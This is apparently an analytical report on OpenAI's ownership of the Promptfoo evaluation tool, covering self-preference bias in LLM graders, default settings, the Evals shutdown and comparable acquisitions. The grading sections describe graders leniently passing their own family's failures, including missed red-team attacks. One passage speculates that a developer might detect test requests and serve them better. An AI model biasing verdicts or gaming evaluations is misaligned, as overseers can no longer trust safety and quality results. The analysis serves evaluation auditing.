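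When the researchers labelled the selections, graders scored those marked as their own about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than those marked as another model's, even when the labels were false. When Ansari and colleagues showed graders the models' names, however, self-preference fell slightly. Promptfoo's standard grading instructions include the output and the rule but not the model's name, so users can keep the grader from knowing which model wrote an answer unless the answer itself reveals it.

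Several other results are mixed:

- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Gemma grader favoured its family by 3.8 percentage points and a Llama grader by 2.6, while a Qwen grader marked its family down by 2.8.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, includes a search for graders that were easier on their own families. The researchers found no strong pattern, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro graded alone.
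- In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers graders that read images as well as text, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a relatively strong self-preference and GPT-4o a relatively low one. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also Promptfoo's listed default for people with only a Google key.

These studies give reason to expect some bias from a GPT grader, but they don't support subtracting a fixed amount from OpenAI's score to correct for it.

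### Why a grader might favour its own family

A grader can favour models from its own family without being programmed to, perhaps because it gives higher marks to writing that resembles its own. Awuni and colleagues found that the grader assigned words in its own family's answers about twice the probability, on average, that it assigned words in other answers. Allowing for this difference removed 61% of the family effect.

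Pombal and colleagues found that familiarity explained less in their experiments. Among freely available models, self-preference was stronger when the grader recognised an answer as its own. The cause is still uncertain, but neither explanation requires the developer to have intended the preference.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, and found that stronger models were often no less biased towards their own answers than weaker ones. Asking graders to compare answers on one criterion at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. In its guide, Promptfoo similarly advises users to split a complicated rule into separate checks.

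### Grading for safety

Self-preference could also affect red teaming, where the grader decides whether an attack succeeded. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, describes a conflict of interest when a model grades a version of itself or a close relative. With Promptfoo's default grader, this conflict would arise whenever someone red-teamed an application built on a GPT model. A lenient grader would miss successful attacks and make the application look safer than it was.

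Promptfoo lets users add instructions and examples that take priority over its standard grading rules, and correct individual verdicts by hand. The instructions may have less effect than users hope. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 safety graders and found that the graders rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with the one they had learned. A bank with an unusual definition of unsafe advice therefore has reason to check that the grader follows it.

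### An invented example

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests on an OpenAI model and a rival's model. Each gives 800 good answers and 200 bad ones, so they are equally good. The grader, another OpenAI model, passes all the good answers, but it also passes 15% of the bad answers from its own family and 5% of the rival's.

The grader therefore passes 30 of the OpenAI model's bad answers and 10 of the rival's. The models score 830 and 810 out of 1,000, or 83% and 81%, so the company sees a two-point lead for the OpenAI model even though the two performed equally well.

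The false lead equals the difference between the two error rates multiplied by the share of answers that are bad. Here that is 10 points times 20%, or 2 points. It would be 5 points if half the answers were bad, and half a point if only 5% were. A biased grader therefore distorts results most on hard tests, which companies often use to compare the best models.

Now the company grades the same answers with a model from the rival's family that has the opposite bias:

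| Grader | Wrong passes, OpenAI model | Wrong passes, rival | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 30 | 10 | 83% and 81% |
| The rival's | 10 | 30 | 81% and 83% |

The winner changes with the grader, so the company knows it can't trust the lead, but it doesn't yet know which grader is right. If the graders never made the same mistake, they would disagree on 80 of the 2,000 answers. People could read those 80 without seeing the models' names, and would find that each grader had been three times as lenient towards models from its own family.

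Pombal and colleagues found that real graders make some of the same mistakes. Comparing graders' verdicts cannot reveal the mistakes they share, so the company also needs people to label a random sample of answers. With 500 answers from each model, the sample would contain about 100 bad answers from each, and the OpenAI grader would have passed about 15 of those from OpenAI's model and 5 of those from the rival's. That difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. With only 200 answers from each model, the grader would have passed about 6 and 2 bad answers, too few to prove much.

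### Checking a real grader

Promptfoo warns users that "GPT prefers GPT outputs" and advises them to use a different model as the grader. But in the first example in its guide, GPT-5.4 grades GPT-5 mini, a different model from the same family. Pombal's and Awuni's groups both found that a grader's bias can extend to other models in its family.

The guide also recommends testing a grader on 30 to 50 examples that people have labelled, and improving the rule until the grader agrees with them more than 90% of the time. It then recommends trying the grader on separate examples and repeating the test weekly. These checks are good for finding an inaccurate grader, but they could easily miss a biased one. The OpenAI grader in the invented example grades about 98% of the answers correctly, so in a sample of 50 it would make about one mistake, and the company would approve it.

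A company comparing developers should measure the grader's mistakes separately for each developer and include plenty of bad answers in the sample, because self-preference shows up mainly when the grader wrongly passes bad answers. It should also check the length of the answers. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average, so a developer whose models write long answers could gain an advantage under any company's grader.

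Using several graders helps if they come from different families. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five families cut GPT-5's advantage on its own programs from a ratio of 20 to about 4. Promptfoo shows users how to set up a vote, but all three graders in its examples are from OpenAI so that they run with a single key. It suggests swapping one for another developer's model, which would still leave two of the three graders from OpenAI.

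### What ownership changes

Even before the sale, using GPT-4 as Promptfoo's default grader could have unintentionally favoured OpenAI's models. A Claude or Gemini grader could likewise favour models from its own family, whoever owned the tool.

The acquisition did give OpenAI control over Promptfoo's default grader. OpenAI can decide which model grades the answers of people who never change the setting, when to replace it, and what instructions it receives. It doesn't have to choose one of its own models. Microsoft also develops models, but the default grader in one of its testing tools is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to the tool's documentation, *Grader*.

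Users would notice a switch to a different default grader, but they could not tell from the public code whether the new model was more lenient towards GPT answers. The studies of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 don't show whether GPT-6 Sol is.

OpenAI could test each new default grader before releasing it. It would need a fixed set of answers from several developers' models, labelled by people who didn't know which model wrote each one. It could then publish how often the grader passed each developer's failing answers. Promptfoo could also warn users when the grader comes from the same family as one of the models they are comparing.

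## How OpenAI has run Promptfoo since March 2026

OpenAI has owned Promptfoo for nearly nine months. It has kept the publicly verifiable promises that it and the founders made in March. Support for Claude is thorough and up to date, but support for Google's newest models has more gaps.

### Licence and releases

The free tool has stayed under the MIT licence. In November, Promptfoo still had a free MIT-licensed version alongside its commercial one.

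OpenAI has also continued to publish versions, though apparently less often. *github promptfoo/promptfoo promptfoo-v0.119.12* (2025) and *github promptfoo/promptfoo 0.120.12* (2026) give release dates of 24 November 2025 and 12 January 2026. Judging by the version numbers, there were about a dozen releases in those seven weeks, or nearly two a week. After the sale, Promptfoo had published 407 versions by 30 April, and Ecosyste.ms counted 411 by 28 May, an increase of one a week.

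Fewer releases don't necessarily mean less work, since each can contain more changes. In April, Promptfoo's main repository had 8,187 commits, or saved changes to the code. A fork stored in August had 8,699, so the team was still busy over the summer.

Promptfoo used to summarise its new features every month. In April, the latest summary in its *Release Notes* was for January. February's would have been due around the time of the sale, when staff were presumably busy with other work. Users could still read the full release history on GitHub.

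### Outside contributions

D'Angelo promised that the team would keep reviewing outside contributions. In the year to June 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, 54 accounts submitted 984 proposed changes, and the team accepted 567, taking two days on average to accept or reject a proposal. These figures include Promptfoo's own staff and automated programs, and only about three of the twelve months came after the sale. OpenAI probably didn't shut outsiders out in the spring, but the figures aren't detailed enough to tell whether it has become a little less welcoming.

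The same figures show that the project depends heavily on its founders. Two accounts that appear to belong to Webster and D'Angelo made 62% of all commits. A third account, "mldangelo-oai", had submitted ten changes by June, so D'Angelo has probably kept working on the public code from inside OpenAI. The founders also made the most detailed promises, and they would no longer be there to keep them if they left.

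### Support for Claude

On 21 November 2026, Promptfoo listed 18 Claude models that users could test through Anthropic's own service. They included Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the last of which Anthropic had released that month. Promptfoo also explained how to reach Claude through Microsoft, Amazon and Google's cloud services.

Promptfoo's support for Claude goes well beyond listing model names. It can distinguish a refusal by Anthropic's safety filter from one written by Claude, and its cost estimates follow Anthropic's rules on which refusals to charge for. If Claude pauses during a long task, Promptfoo resumes it up to five times. Keeping this support up to date requires someone at Promptfoo to follow Anthropic's changes closely, which is the opposite of what critics feared.

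### Support for Gemini 4

Promptfoo's support for Google's models has been more mixed. On 10 October, the newest general-purpose model in Promptfoo's *Google AI / Gemini* was Gemini 3.8 Flash. By 2 December, Promptfoo supported Gemini 4 Argon, a restricted version of Argon for cyber defence, and the faster Gemini 4 Hydrogen. It also included the models' prices and removed or rejected settings they don't accept. Google Cloud's *Google models* lists Argon and the cyber version as generally available.

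Promptfoo did not list two other Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google opened Carbon to selected users on 28 October and released Neon on 18 November. Limited access might explain Carbon's absence, although Promptfoo lists other restricted models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. Pydantic, which develops an open-source library for connecting programs to models, already lists Carbon among Google's latest models.

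Promptfoo also seems to have neglected users who have only a Google API key. The default grader it lists for them is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to retire from its Vertex cloud service on 20 October. Outside Vertex, Google had already restricted the model to existing users.

### Delays before and after the sale

The dates of Promptfoo's release notes and documentation set limits on how long it took to add each developer's models:

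| Model | Released | In Promptfoo | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the sale** | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | By the end of November | At most 18 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | By the end of November | At most 12 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 24 November | None |
| **After the sale** | | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | By 20 November | At most 19 days |
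| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | By 21 November | At most 20 days |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Not listed on 2 December | At least 14 days |

Before the sale, Promptfoo supported Claude Opus 4.5 on the day Anthropic released it. The later dates are too imprecise to show whether it is still that fast, but they don't suggest that it now supports Anthropic's models weeks after OpenAI's.

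Promptfoo may now be taking longer to add Google's models, since Neon's delay is already longer than the longest possible delay for Gemini 3 Pro. But one model is weak evidence, and Promptfoo may support Neon in its code before documenting it. Faster support is possible. LiteLLM, which gives developers a single interface to many companies' models, added both GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on launch day, according to its *day 0 support*.

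### Default settings that could affect a comparison

A tool that supports every model can still treat them differently. Unless the user chooses another limit, Promptfoo limits Claude's output to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), or to 2,048 for the reasoning and answer combined if Claude reasons first. For OpenAI's reasoning models, Promptfoo's *OpenAI* documentation gives no default limit.

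If both models need 3,000 tokens to work through a customer's complicated refund dispute, the default settings let GPT-6.2 Sol finish its answer, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs out of tokens and probably fails the test. The comparison table would then show a win for OpenAI that came entirely from the settings.

One innocent explanation is that Anthropic requires a limit in every request and OpenAI doesn't, so Promptfoo has to choose a number for Claude. The difference may well be older than the sale. Promptfoo advises users to set the limit themselves when they compare models, but its team could remove most of the problem by raising Claude's limit.

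When someone logs in with a Claude Code subscription instead of an ordinary access key, Promptfoo also begins every request by telling Claude that it is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Promptfoo says this kind of login requires the text. A shop that tested its customer assistant this way would give Claude an instruction that the other models didn't receive.

Promptfoo also labels its requests to OpenAI's models as coming from Promptfoo, unless the user changes the label. OpenAI can therefore distinguish many tests from ordinary use. In principle, a model developer could treat test requests better to improve its scores, though nothing suggests that OpenAI does so.

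### OpenAI closes its own evaluation service

OpenAI's most important decision about Promptfoo since the sale was to close Evals, its own evaluation service, and send Evals customers to Promptfoo. It announced the decision on 3 June and scheduled the shutdown for 30 November.

*OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that the closure covered the dashboard, the API and the graders. Gonzales warned that a test that never runs can be harder to notice than one that fails, because a company's release system may still approve the new version. A company that missed the deadline might therefore unknowingly ship an untested application.

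OpenAI left customers to rebuild their evals by hand. Its documentation for the old service gives the example of sorting IT support tickets into hardware, software and other. The developer uploads a file of correctly labeled tickets, such as one labeled "Hardware" for a monitor that won't turn on. The service sends each ticket to a model and checks whether the answer matches the label exactly.

The developer can move this eval to Promptfoo by copying the prompt into a configuration file, naming the model, entering the tickets as test cases and adding an exact-match check for each label. A small suite like this is easy to rebuild, especially if the developer kept the original file of tickets. Moving an eval of an application that uses tools or several agents takes more work because the developer also has to connect those to Promptfoo.

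Tests with a grader are harder to move, as OpenAI warned in its guide. If a chatbot's score falls from 92% to 88% after the move, the developer can't immediately tell whether the chatbot got worse or the grading got stricter.

### The missing export button

OpenAI's instructions for moving evals to Promptfoo confused at least one user. In *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's developer forum, cboisen asked where to find a button that the migration guide said would export an eval as a configuration Promptfoo could run. The only export cboisen could find produced a JSONL file, a text file with one record per line.

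Another forum member explained that there were two kinds of export. One contained everything needed to rerun an eval but wasn't available for every type. The other, the JSONL file, contained only the results of a finished run. By October, OpenAI described only the manual method in its guide and noted that this method didn't require an export feature. It is unclear whether the button ever worked for anyone.

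Promptfoo later added a way to import the results file as a historical record. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, the imported record includes the test inputs, the scores and, where the file has them, the model's answers. Promptfoo can't turn the file into a working eval because OpenAI left out the test definitions.

A developer could still check whether the grading had changed by running the old answers through the new Promptfoo grader and comparing its verdicts with the old ones. If many verdicts differed, the grading had changed. Only customers who had downloaded their results before the service closed could do this.

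### Who benefits from the move

OpenAI has a stronger reason to maintain the free tool because it sent its own customers to Promptfoo. Those customers would be angry if OpenAI abandoned a second testing product soon after the first.

The decision also makes more developers dependent on software that OpenAI controls. If OpenAI changed the terms in 2028, the change would affect people who had moved to Promptfoo because OpenAI closed the service they were using, rather than for Promptfoo's independence.

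However, these customers depended on OpenAI even more before the move, when it could turn off their evals. They can now run their tests with a saved copy of Promptfoo, at least if they don't need the hosted service.

The number of people who have moved is unknown. Promptfoo's monthly npm downloads rose from about 353,000 in late 2025 to about 416,000 by the start of June 2026, before OpenAI announced the end of Evals. Downloads also vary a lot, and a single week in April had more than half the 416,000 figure.

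### OpenAI Red Teaming

OpenAI now offers a managed red-teaming service for large companies. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes it as suitable for companies that need more coordination, review and reporting than a tool on one person's computer can provide. OpenAI also recommends Promptfoo for people who want open-source red teaming.

Unlike the free tool, the managed service restricts what customers may test. They may submit only code and other assets that they own or have clear authorisation to test, and they need OpenAI's written permission to use the service to analyse or report weaknesses in open-source or other third-party code.

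Suppose the online shop's assistant uses an open-source library to read customers' order files. The shop could submit its own assistant to OpenAI Red Teaming. To look for weaknesses in the library, it would need OpenAI's permission, even though the library's licence already lets anyone study the code. Most software contains a lot of open-source code, so it could be hard to distinguish testing an application from testing its components.

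OpenAI gives no reason for the rule. A likely reason is that automated attacks could find security flaws in widely used software faster than volunteers could fix them. The rule would also let OpenAI decide which outside projects its customers may investigate, including its competitors' software.

The MIT licence has no such condition. A researcher can use the free tool to test an open-source agent and publish the results without asking OpenAI. The researcher still has to obey computer-crime laws and the terms of any model or hosted service involved, but permission to use Promptfoo's code doesn't depend on which system is being tested.

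### Frontier and the paid products

In March, OpenAI promised to make automated security testing a native part of Frontier. By early December, it had apparently not announced that the feature was ready. OpenAI Red Teaming is the closest visible product, but OpenAI doesn't mention Frontier when describing it or say whether it runs on Promptfoo's code.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI has moved existing free features into a paid product. In November, the free tool still had commands for red teaming, checking model files for security problems, and scanning changes to an application's code, a feature Promptfoo had introduced a year earlier. Promptfoo already listed some features separately for paying Enterprise customers before the sale.

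The presence of a command doesn't show how well it works. The code scanner, for example, has settings for a Promptfoo access key and server address. OpenAI could also reserve its best new attacks for the managed service, much as critics feared it would do with Frontier.

OpenAI promised to keep supporting Promptfoo's existing customers, and the commercial version was still on sale in November. OpenAI therefore has two paid red-teaming products for similar customers, and it would make sense to combine them eventually. Companies that bought On-Premise would have the most to lose from that, because a service OpenAI runs may not give them the same isolation.

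### How much nine months can show

Some of the most pessimistic predictions from March look wrong. OpenAI has added detailed support for Claude Fable 5.2 and sent its own customers to the free tool, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to close the code quickly or push out rival models.

The record is much weaker evidence about the next few years. Suppose an unreliable owner has a 50% chance of breaking its licence promise in any given year, and a reliable one has a 5% chance. The unreliable owner would still keep the promise for nine months about 59% of the time, compared with 96% for the reliable one. Someone who initially thought OpenAI was equally likely to be either should now put the chance that it is reliable at about 62%.

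Even that may be too generous, because the risk probably changes from year to year. Redis kept its licence promise for about six years and broke it when cloud companies were making money from its software. OpenAI has not yet had a comparable reason to break its promise. Its conduct will be more informative once Frontier includes security testing, because every improvement to the free tool could then make the paid one harder to sell.

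## What happened to other shared tools bought by interested companies

Someone who distrusts OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo might expect OpenAI to close the service to outsiders or change the licence, or might expect rival developers to withdraw. Similar deals show how each can happen.

The owners of Terraform and Redis both changed the tools' licences, but neither owner was developing AI models. Six deals from 2025 and 2026 are closer to Promptfoo's, because each involved a model developer and a tool or supplier that many companies used. OpenAI agreed to buy neptune.ai and Astral, and Anthropic bought Bun. Anthropic also hired most of Humanloop's technical staff, Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, and OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf fell through. These cases were selected because they resemble Promptfoo's, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

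### Neptune and Humanloop closed their services

Neptune.ai sold an experiment tracker, software that records what happens during a model's training. A researcher who trains a model with ten different settings can use it to see which version learns fastest and where one went wrong. OpenAI (2025) announced on 3 December that it had agreed to buy the company, which had already been developing tools with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI planned to build Neptune's software deep into its own training systems and made no promises to outside users.

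Neptune told its customers the same day that the service would close. According to its transition guide (Neptune, 2025), the company stopped accepting new customers at once and gave existing ones three months to export their data. It offered refunds for unused time and published instructions for moving to several competing products. The service went offline on 6 March 2026. Neptune's *Service shutdown overview* states that the company permanently deleted all the data and can't recover it, so customers who missed the deadline lost any data they had not exported.

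Three days after the shutdown, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo.

Neptune customers who ran the software on their own servers also had to replace it eventually. Neptune negotiated a timetable with each of them and warned them to download all the program files before it deleted its online copies on 8 March. Promptfoo's On-Premise customers are in a similar position, since their right to keep using the paid features presumably depends on their contracts.

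Neptune left its public code on GitHub in read-only form. That was little help to customers of the hosted service, because the code sends records to Neptune's servers and is useless without them. If Promptfoo's hosted service closed, the free tool would lose much less, mainly the hosted red-teaming tests.

Neptune promised not to transfer customer content or personal information to OpenAI, an assurance that Promptfoo's users don't have. Neptune was shutting down its service, while Promptfoo still has to run one, but Neptune's promise shows that a company joining OpenAI can make a plain commitment about its customers' data.

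Humanloop, a London company founded in 2020, had a product closer to Promptfoo's. It sold a platform on which businesses tested and compared language models. In July 2025 it told customers that it would close after entering "a process to be acquired", according to City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry*. Humanloop (2025) announced on 13 August that it had joined Anthropic and that the platform would shut on 8 September, after which customers would permanently lose access to their data. It had stopped billing them at the end of July.

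Humanloop described the deal as an acquisition, but Anthropic told City AM that it had bought neither the company nor its intellectual property. It had hired the three founders and most of the engineers and researchers. Customers still lost the product, which shows that a model developer can end a shared evaluation product without owning it, by hiring the people who maintain it.

In both cases the buyer mainly wanted the team or its technology for internal work and had little reason to keep serving outsiders. OpenAI has more reason to keep Promptfoo's free tool available because it has sent its former Evals customers there, but that doesn't protect the existing Enterprise service.

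### Bun kept its licence but lost much of its team

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Claude Code and competing coding agents such as OpenCode are built on it. Anthropic therefore acquired software that some of its rivals depended on, much as OpenAI did with Promptfoo.

The promises about Bun were clearer than those about Promptfoo. Anthropic wrote in its own announcement that Bun would "remain open source and MIT-licensed", while OpenAI made the equivalent promise about Promptfoo in a post on X. Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, added that the same team would keep actively maintaining the software and developing it in public. He also explained that Anthropic would want to look after Bun because Claude Code breaks if Bun does.

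Six months later, RedMonk's *What Bun Can Tell Us About AI, Open Source and Anthropic* (2026) found that Bun was still MIT-licensed, active and public, but the promise about the team had not been kept. Of about seven employees RedMonk could identify from before the sale, at least four had left or stopped contributing. Another had made 745 commits before the sale and one after it. RedMonk cautioned that people may have left for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

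Outside contributions to Bun also fell sharply and did not recover. RedMonk found this unsurprising, since helping a small start-up is different from doing unpaid work for a rich AI company. Outsiders had never written much of Bun's code, so the loss barely slowed development. It matters more for a future fork, because the number of outsiders able to maintain one can shrink even if the owner honours the open-source licence for years.

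AI now does most of the work on Bun. Automated accounts have made at least half the commits in most months since the sale, and more than 80% at the peak. Sumner said his team had largely stopped typing code themselves before it joined Anthropic. If AI can do most of the maintenance, a fork of Promptfoo might need fewer people than OpenTofu or Valkey did, though someone would still have to pay for the models and check their work.

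Bun's biggest project since the sale was moving its code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun (2026) disclosed that Sumner had used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite. The work seems to have delayed public releases. Sumner announced version 1.4 for 7 July, but Bun's team released it on 20 August, 100 days after the previous stable version. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen complained of repeated false promises about the date and counted more than 5,000 proposed code changes waiting for a decision.

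Anthropic's Claude Code began running Bun's Rust rewrite on 17 June. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed that it was using the rewrite by searching the installed program for traces of it. Other developers could install test versions, but Anthropic used the rewrite in a commercial product about two months before outsiders got a stable release. OpenAI could similarly put new Promptfoo tests into Frontier first and add them to the free tool later, without breaking any promise.

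The delay was temporary. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced another release on 10 October that fixed 166 issues. Nothing suggests that the licence has changed since RedMonk's review.

Bun's record is therefore encouraging about the licence, but it isn't evidence of whether an owner will run a fair comparison, because Bun doesn't rank anyone's models. If Anthropic made Bun slower or less reliable, Claude Code would suffer along with its competitors. A Promptfoo setting that put Claude at a disadvantage would do OpenAI much less harm.

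### Astral's tools are still free and maintained

OpenAI announced its purchase of Astral on 19 March 2026, ten days after the Promptfoo announcement. Astral makes three popular open-source tools for Python. The best known are uv, which installs the packages a program needs, and Ruff, which checks code for mistakes. OpenAI (2026) said it "plans to support" the tools and that Astral's staff would join the Codex team. Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, promised in Astral's announcement to "keep building in the open". OpenAI didn't mention a licence in its own announcement.

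The tools have continued to develop. Astral released a major update to uv on 28 July (*Release 0.12.0*, 2026). A security problem in October was a better test of whether anyone was maintaining uv. eMudhra had created some of its security certificates so badly that anyone could work out their secret keys. Computers use such certificates to check that they have reached a genuine website, and uv contains its own list of issuers to trust. According to Nesbitt's *This Week in Package Management* (2026), Astral published two corrected versions in the same week that the maintainers of competing tools fixed theirs.

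The Institute for Research Software's *Software Sustainability and Companies* still described Ruff as MIT-licensed in September 2026, but considered it too early to predict the tool's future. OpenAI's acquisition needed regulators' approval, and the company gave no closing date in March, so some of this work may have happened before it took control.

Python developers have been patient so far. In *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a discussion on Python's official forum, one participant saw no need for a fork because Astral was paying for more development than any fork could, but worried that OpenAI might move the staff to other work. That worry is at least as serious for Promptfoo, which depends heavily on its founders.

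OpenAI is still buying companies of this kind. On 4 November 2026 it announced that it would acquire Pierre, which runs a code-hosting service and publishes open-source libraries. The deal is too recent to have an outcome, but it will be useful to watch because Pierre, like Promptfoo, has both open code and a service that its owner could switch off.

### Rivals withdrew from Windsurf and Scale AI

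Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In spring 2025, it let customers choose among models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. In May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had given Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting off nearly all of its direct access to Claude.

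Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TechCrunch that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. The prospect of OpenAI owning Windsurf was enough for Anthropic to limit its Claude access, though nobody had accused Windsurf of treating Claude unfairly and OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July, Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and the coding company Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf. Cognition then announced that Windsurf's customers had full access to Claude again.

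Scale AI lost customers after Meta bought a stake in it. Scale organises people to label data and write example answers, which AI developers use to train and test their models. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with it. Google had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year.

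The tasks that a developer sends to a supplier like Scale can show what the developer's next model will do and where its current one is weak. Scale said that it would remain independent and protect customers' data, but this apparently didn't satisfy Google. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but said it had begun reducing that work months earlier, so Meta's investment can't fully explain the decision.

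Google's reaction supports the argument that a supplier can lose customers over a conflict of interest before anyone shows that it misused their data. However, Scale was unusually vulnerable because much of its income came from a few large AI developers that competed directly with Meta. Most of Promptfoo's users are ordinary software companies with less to fear from OpenAI.

### Why a rival can't easily cut Promptfoo off

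Windsurf bought access to Claude and resold it as part of a subscription, so Anthropic could remove Claude for thousands of people by restricting one customer. Promptfoo's users run evals with their own API keys, so Anthropic could not cut them off by restricting Promptfoo.

During the Windsurf dispute, customers who lost access to Claude through their subscription could still use it in the editor by entering an API key they had bought from Anthropic.

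To keep Claude out of Promptfoo, Anthropic would have to refuse requests from its own paying customers because of the software that sent them. It could try to detect that software or forbid it in its terms of service, but a customer could get around a technical block by sending the same questions from a short script. Anthropic would also be turning away companies that were deciding whether to buy Claude, and leaving OpenAI with one fewer competitor in the results.

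Even when users supply their own keys, Anthropic and Google could refuse to give Promptfoo's staff early access to new models or help with technical problems, which would delay support for those models. They could also stop using Promptfoo for their own tests, following Google's example at Scale. They would have the most reason to do this for tests that go through the hosted service, where OpenAI could receive prompts and responses.

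Competitors might stop contributing code. RedMonk argues that few companies will work on a competitor's project, because they would be subsidising it. Anthropic faced this problem with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software, which it launched in November 2024. RedMonk judged that the protocol had become an industry standard within three months, and Anthropic gave it to a neutral foundation about ten months after that. A model developer can therefore hand over a tool that its rivals use, at least when it gains more from their participation than from sole control.

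### The deals compared

The table includes Promptfoo for comparison.

| Tool | Open code or closed service | Who held the data | Who could leave, and how | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Closed service, with a self-hosted version | Neptune, or the customer if self-hosted | Customers, by exporting in time | Service closed after three months; Neptune deleted the data |
| Humanloop | Closed service | Humanloop | Customers, by exporting in time | Service closed within two months or so of the first warning |
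| Bun | Open code | Users | Anyone, by forking | Still MIT-licensed in June 2026; most of the known team left |
| Astral | Open code | Users | Anyone, by forking | Releases continue; no known licence change |
| Windsurf | Closed product | Windsurf handled users' requests | Anthropic, by restricting access | Lost most direct access to Claude, then regained it under another owner |
| Scale AI | Closed service | Scale | Customers, by changing supplier | Google reportedly planned to leave; OpenAI ended its work |
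| Promptfoo | Open tool with a hosted service | Users for evals; Promptfoo for hosted tests | Anyone, by forking, but without the hosted tests | Still MIT-licensed; no rival has publicly withdrawn |

In this small group, the owners kept the open code available and shut down both closed evaluation and tracking services. The licence may not be the only reason for this difference. Anthropic runs Claude Code on Bun, and OpenAI wants Astral's tools for Codex, which had more than two million weekly users when the deal was announced. Both owners would need to maintain the software even if nobody else used it. Promptfoo's free tool will have the same protection only if OpenAI builds its own products on the public code and doesn't keep a separate internal version.

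### Older purchases took longer to go wrong

All six deals happened within the past year and a half, and some earlier buyers took longer than that to change course. The Institute for Research Software gives the example of Red Hat, a company known for supporting open-source software, which IBM agreed to buy in 2018. The institute's writer recalled little public worry at the time about what IBM would do. Two years later, Red Hat announced the end of CentOS, its free version of Linux.

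After Oracle bought Sun Microsystems, it greatly reduced the number of developers working on OpenOffice, Sun's free alternative to Microsoft Office. Contributors unhappy with Oracle's management soon started a fork, LibreOffice, which is still widely used.

OpenOffice differs from Terraform and Redis because its contributors left over neglect rather than a new licence. They could also draw on an experienced group of outside developers, which Promptfoo lacks.
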